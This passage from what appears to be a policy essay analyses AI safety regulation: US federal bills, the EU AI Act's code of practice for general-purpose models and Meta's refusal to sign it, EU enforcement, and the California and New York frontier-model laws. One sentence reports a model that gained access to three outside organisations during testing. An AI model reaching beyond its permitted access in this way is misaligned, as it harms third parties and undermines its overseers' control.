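Rubio-Licht reported that OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act in September, when the bill would have required labs to admit outside evaluators. OpenAI had already promised to admit them, so the requirement would mostly have affected competitors that had not. The DNA companies that screen their orders supported a screening law for much the same reason.

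The SAFE AI Act would do the most to prevent a single lab from setting the pace, because the government could require every American developer to slow down at once. But most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law. The MONITOR Act would stop a careless lab from releasing a dangerous model, but approval before release does not by itself prevent accidents during training or internal use. Amodei wants legislation to cover those stages too, with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

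Any of these laws would apply to Microsoft and Amazon as well as the six signatories. They would have less effect on a Chinese company that publishes a model for anyone to download, since the US government could restrict the company's American business but could not recall the model. Trump opposed new federal legislation when he signed the accord, and Speaker Johnson called agreement in Congress "elusive".

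## The EU code of practice: one refusal with a law behind it

Meta has refused to sign a voluntary EU code of practice that most of its rivals accepted. The EU published the code, which covers general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks), on 10 July 2025, and Meta announced its refusal eight days later. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in full, and none of them has withdrawn.

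AI developers in Europe had less to gain by following Meta than the distillers had by following Seagram, because the AI Act binds every company that offers such models there, whether or not it signs the code. The EU code is the closest thing to a natural experiment on how a legal backstop affects a voluntary AI standard, but only one company refused outright, and there is no similar code without a law to compare it with.

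### What a company signs

The code has three chapters. The first two, on transparency and copyright, apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. The third, on safety and security, applies only to the few companies whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk if training a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

Under the safety chapter, a company writes a framework for managing these risks and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules. Before releasing a model, the company examines at least four dangers: cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, loss of human control, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It tests the model, normally with outside evaluators, decides whether the risk is acceptable by criteria it set beforehand, and reports its reasoning to the AI Office. It must also protect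 the model's weights and report serious incidents, the most urgent within two days.

Much of this resembles the labs' own safety policies, but a regulator receives the documents and can question them.

As with the EU's code on marking AI content, signatories can prove that they obey the Act by following the code, while other companies have to make their own case. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that other companies compare their measures with the code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller fines.

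### Who refused, and what they refused

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He argued that the code created legal uncertainty, went far beyond the Act and would hold back AI developers and the European companies that build on their models.

xAI took a middle course. On 31 July it announced that it would sign only the safety chapter, as Outlook Business (2025) reported. It considered the other two harmful to innovation and called the copyright rules an overreach. Among the first 26 signatories, Kroet (2025) listed Mistral of France and Aleph Alpha of Germany alongside the big American companies. There were no Chinese developers on the list, according to TechInformed. The US government, for its part, accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

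Meta signed other commitments in 2026, including the EU's separate code on marking AI content and the White House accord. It had also published its own safety framework in February 2025, so it may already do much of what the safety chapter requires. That would make it one of Lenox's loners rather than a defector. Outsiders can't tell, because whatever Meta shows the AI Office is confidential.

The list has since shrunk to 21 full signatories plus xAI. Accexible and AI Alignment Solutions, two small firms on the European Commission's (2025) original list, are no longer there, and the Commission gives no reason. Some of the missing firms may have discovered that they did not make general-purpose models and did not need the code. All the large developers that signed are still on the list, and none appears to have cited Meta's refusal as a reason to leave.

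### Why refusing saves so little

Suppose that meeting the Act's duties costs a lab 10 and the code's extra measures cost another 1. Proving compliance costs 1 for a lab that signs and 3 for a lab that has to make its own case. Signing then costs 12, compared with 13 for refusing, so most labs sign.

Meta might think the code's extra measures would cost it 4. Signing would then cost it 15, so refusing saves it 2. But it still spends 13 while its rivals spend 12, so it has no cost advantage to help it take their customers. Its refusal also doesn't change the choice they face.

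Without the Act, a lab that refused would spend nothing while its rivals kept spending 12. That is much closer to the six labs' position in the earlier example.

The argument depends on Meta expecting the Commission to enforce the Act. If Meta expected nobody to check, it could ignore the duties and save far more than the cost of signing. A signatory could cheat for the same reason, so weak enforcement would endanger the protection even if no company withdrew from the code.

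### What changed in August 2026

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Models already on the market when the duties began, such as Meta's Llama 4, have until August 2027 to comply.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order a company to reduce a risk and have a model withdrawn from the European market. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published by the Commission, says these powers are for cases where talks with a company are not enough. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Meta took in about $201 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would be about $6 billion, a kind of penalty the six labs lacked.

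EU lawmakers delayed part of the Act in 2026. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, which cover uses of AI in areas such as hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). As Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out while the package was still under negotiation, the delay did not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, so the law behind the code stayed in place.

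The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected companies to have signed the code by then, or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. He is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, so he has seen how the office works. If he is right, the office uses the code to assess even companies that rejected it. Meta would then still have to follow most of the code, despite not signing it.

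### How the AI Office has treated Meta

The European Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). It did not name the companies. It asked the developers of the most advanced models how they protect those models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release.

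Some advanced developers received no such questions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said this was because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) cites a Euractiv report that Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral had not replied when asked whether they had received any. It is therefore unclear whether Meta has faced more questions than the signatories, as the guidelines said it might. The Commission has announced no action against Meta.

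The first companies in serious trouble, OpenAI and Anthropic, are both signatories. OpenAI faces questions about the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic about a model that gained access to three outside organisations during testing in the summer of 2026. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November the Commission asked for more, including how the two companies had changed their safety practices since. By early December it was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

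Signing the code evidently does not protect a company whose models cause an incident. That may make the code a little less attractive, but leaving it would not help OpenAI or Anthropic, because the Commission is investigating them under the Act.

But the Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, so lawyers dispute whether it covers them. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission turns out to be wrong and the Act does not cover such testing, signatories will have promised to manage risks during development that their rivals have no legal duty to manage. A company could then save money by staying outside the code, and Meta's refusal would matter more.

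### Was it really the law?

The large developers may have stayed mainly because the safety chapter required little extra work. Most had already promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and the chapter built on that practice. xAI's choice supports this explanation, because it had no wish to please the EU but still accepted the safety chapter while turning down the other two.

Ease of compliance explains less about why labs signed the copyright chapter. Meta and xAI both accepted some bad publicity to avoid it, so it was presumably a burden, yet OpenAI, Google and the others signed it and did not ask for xAI's arrangement. The better explanation seems to me to be that the Act requires every provider to have a copyright policy anyway. For the safety chapter, I think ease of compliance mattered about as much as the law. A harder test will come when following the safety chapter means holding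 back a profitable model.

Signing also commits a lab to little if the duties are vague. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, points out that the AI Office partly enforces definitions that the companies wrote. A lab decides what counts as safe enough and when it has tested enough, and it doesn't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public classification of such choices so that the office can compare labs. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter whose signatories include the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They write that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

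Compliance seems weak even where the duty is fairly clear. The Act requires every provider to publish a summary of the content used to train a model. Several leading companies' disclosures were still vague in January 2026, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*. A full list of signatories is therefore good evidence that the agreement has survived, but much weaker evidence that it protects anyone.

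Meta also posed little threat to its rivals in 2025. By its own figures, the first of its new Muse models, released in April 2026, scored 52 on an index where the leaders scored 57. Meta's refusal to sign the code would have drawn few customers away from OpenAI or Anthropic, whereas the distillers could expect to lose sales to Seagram. Meta became somewhat more of a threat in October, when it released Muse Wonder and claimed that the model matched ChatGPT and Claude at coding and professional work.

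Constantin (2026) notes in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta would have to give the AI Office less documentation if it published the model's weights under a genuinely free licence. But the Act's exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. If Muse Wonder is as capable as Meta claims, it probably falls in that group, and publishing the weights would not release Meta from the safety duties.

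It is too early to tell how well the Commission will enforce the Act. By early December 2026, four months after its enforcement powers began, the Commission had not fined any model developer. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI said the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The AI Office had 145 staff in July, but only 38 worked in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission had asked for 38 more staff.

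Political pressure may matter as much as staffing. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. If such pressure made the Commission more lenient with American labs, both Meta and the signatories would have less reason to comply.

Still, no large signatory left during the first year, when the Commission could not yet fine anyone. The signatories may have stayed because fines would become possible in August 2026, or because the code required too little of them to be worth leaving. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reports that in late July 2026, just before the power to fine began, OpenAI set out how its practices matched the code, which at least suggests that the company had the date in mind.

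### California and New York make labs keep their own promises

Two American states have taken a different approach, with laws that require large developers to have a safety policy and follow it, but mostly let each company decide what the policy contains.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, what they do about them and how they protect unreleased models from theft. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not make misleading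 statements about how they follow their frameworks.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have set a minimum for every lab by barring companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's.

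These laws deal well with two of the three kinds of defector. A large developer cannot stay outside, because it must publish a framework whether or not its rivals do. A developer that cheats by not following its published framework breaks the law, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in sales and trivial for the biggest labs, which might be hurt more by bad publicity from a lawsuit.

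A lab that wants to leave can easily do so, because it may weaken its framework at any time. SB 53 only requires it to publish the new version, with its reasons, within 30 days of a significant change, and "our competitors have weaker safeguards" would presumably be an acceptable reason. The law would therefore not stop a lab from using a competitor clause, but it would make the change public, so rivals could see it.

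Anthropic's rewrite of its safety policy in February 2026 did not test this rule. The company had published a separate framework the previous December to comply with SB 53, and described its older policy as voluntary. A lab can promise the state only what it is sure it can deliver, and keep its more ambitious promises in a document the state does not enforce. This is legally sensible, but it means the promises most likely to give way under competition have no law behind them.

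It can also be hard to tell whether a lab has followed its own safety framework, even when the law requires it to. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also work independently for long periods, but accepted that the wording was ambiguous. A company that writes its own rules can write them loosely, and a court would then have to decide what they mean.

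The EU can go further because the AI Act requires companies to reduce systemic risks as well as describe how they handle them. If a lab rewrote its European framework to allow a dangerous release, the AI Office could order it to reduce the risk or withdraw the model, even if the lab had fully complied with the new framework.
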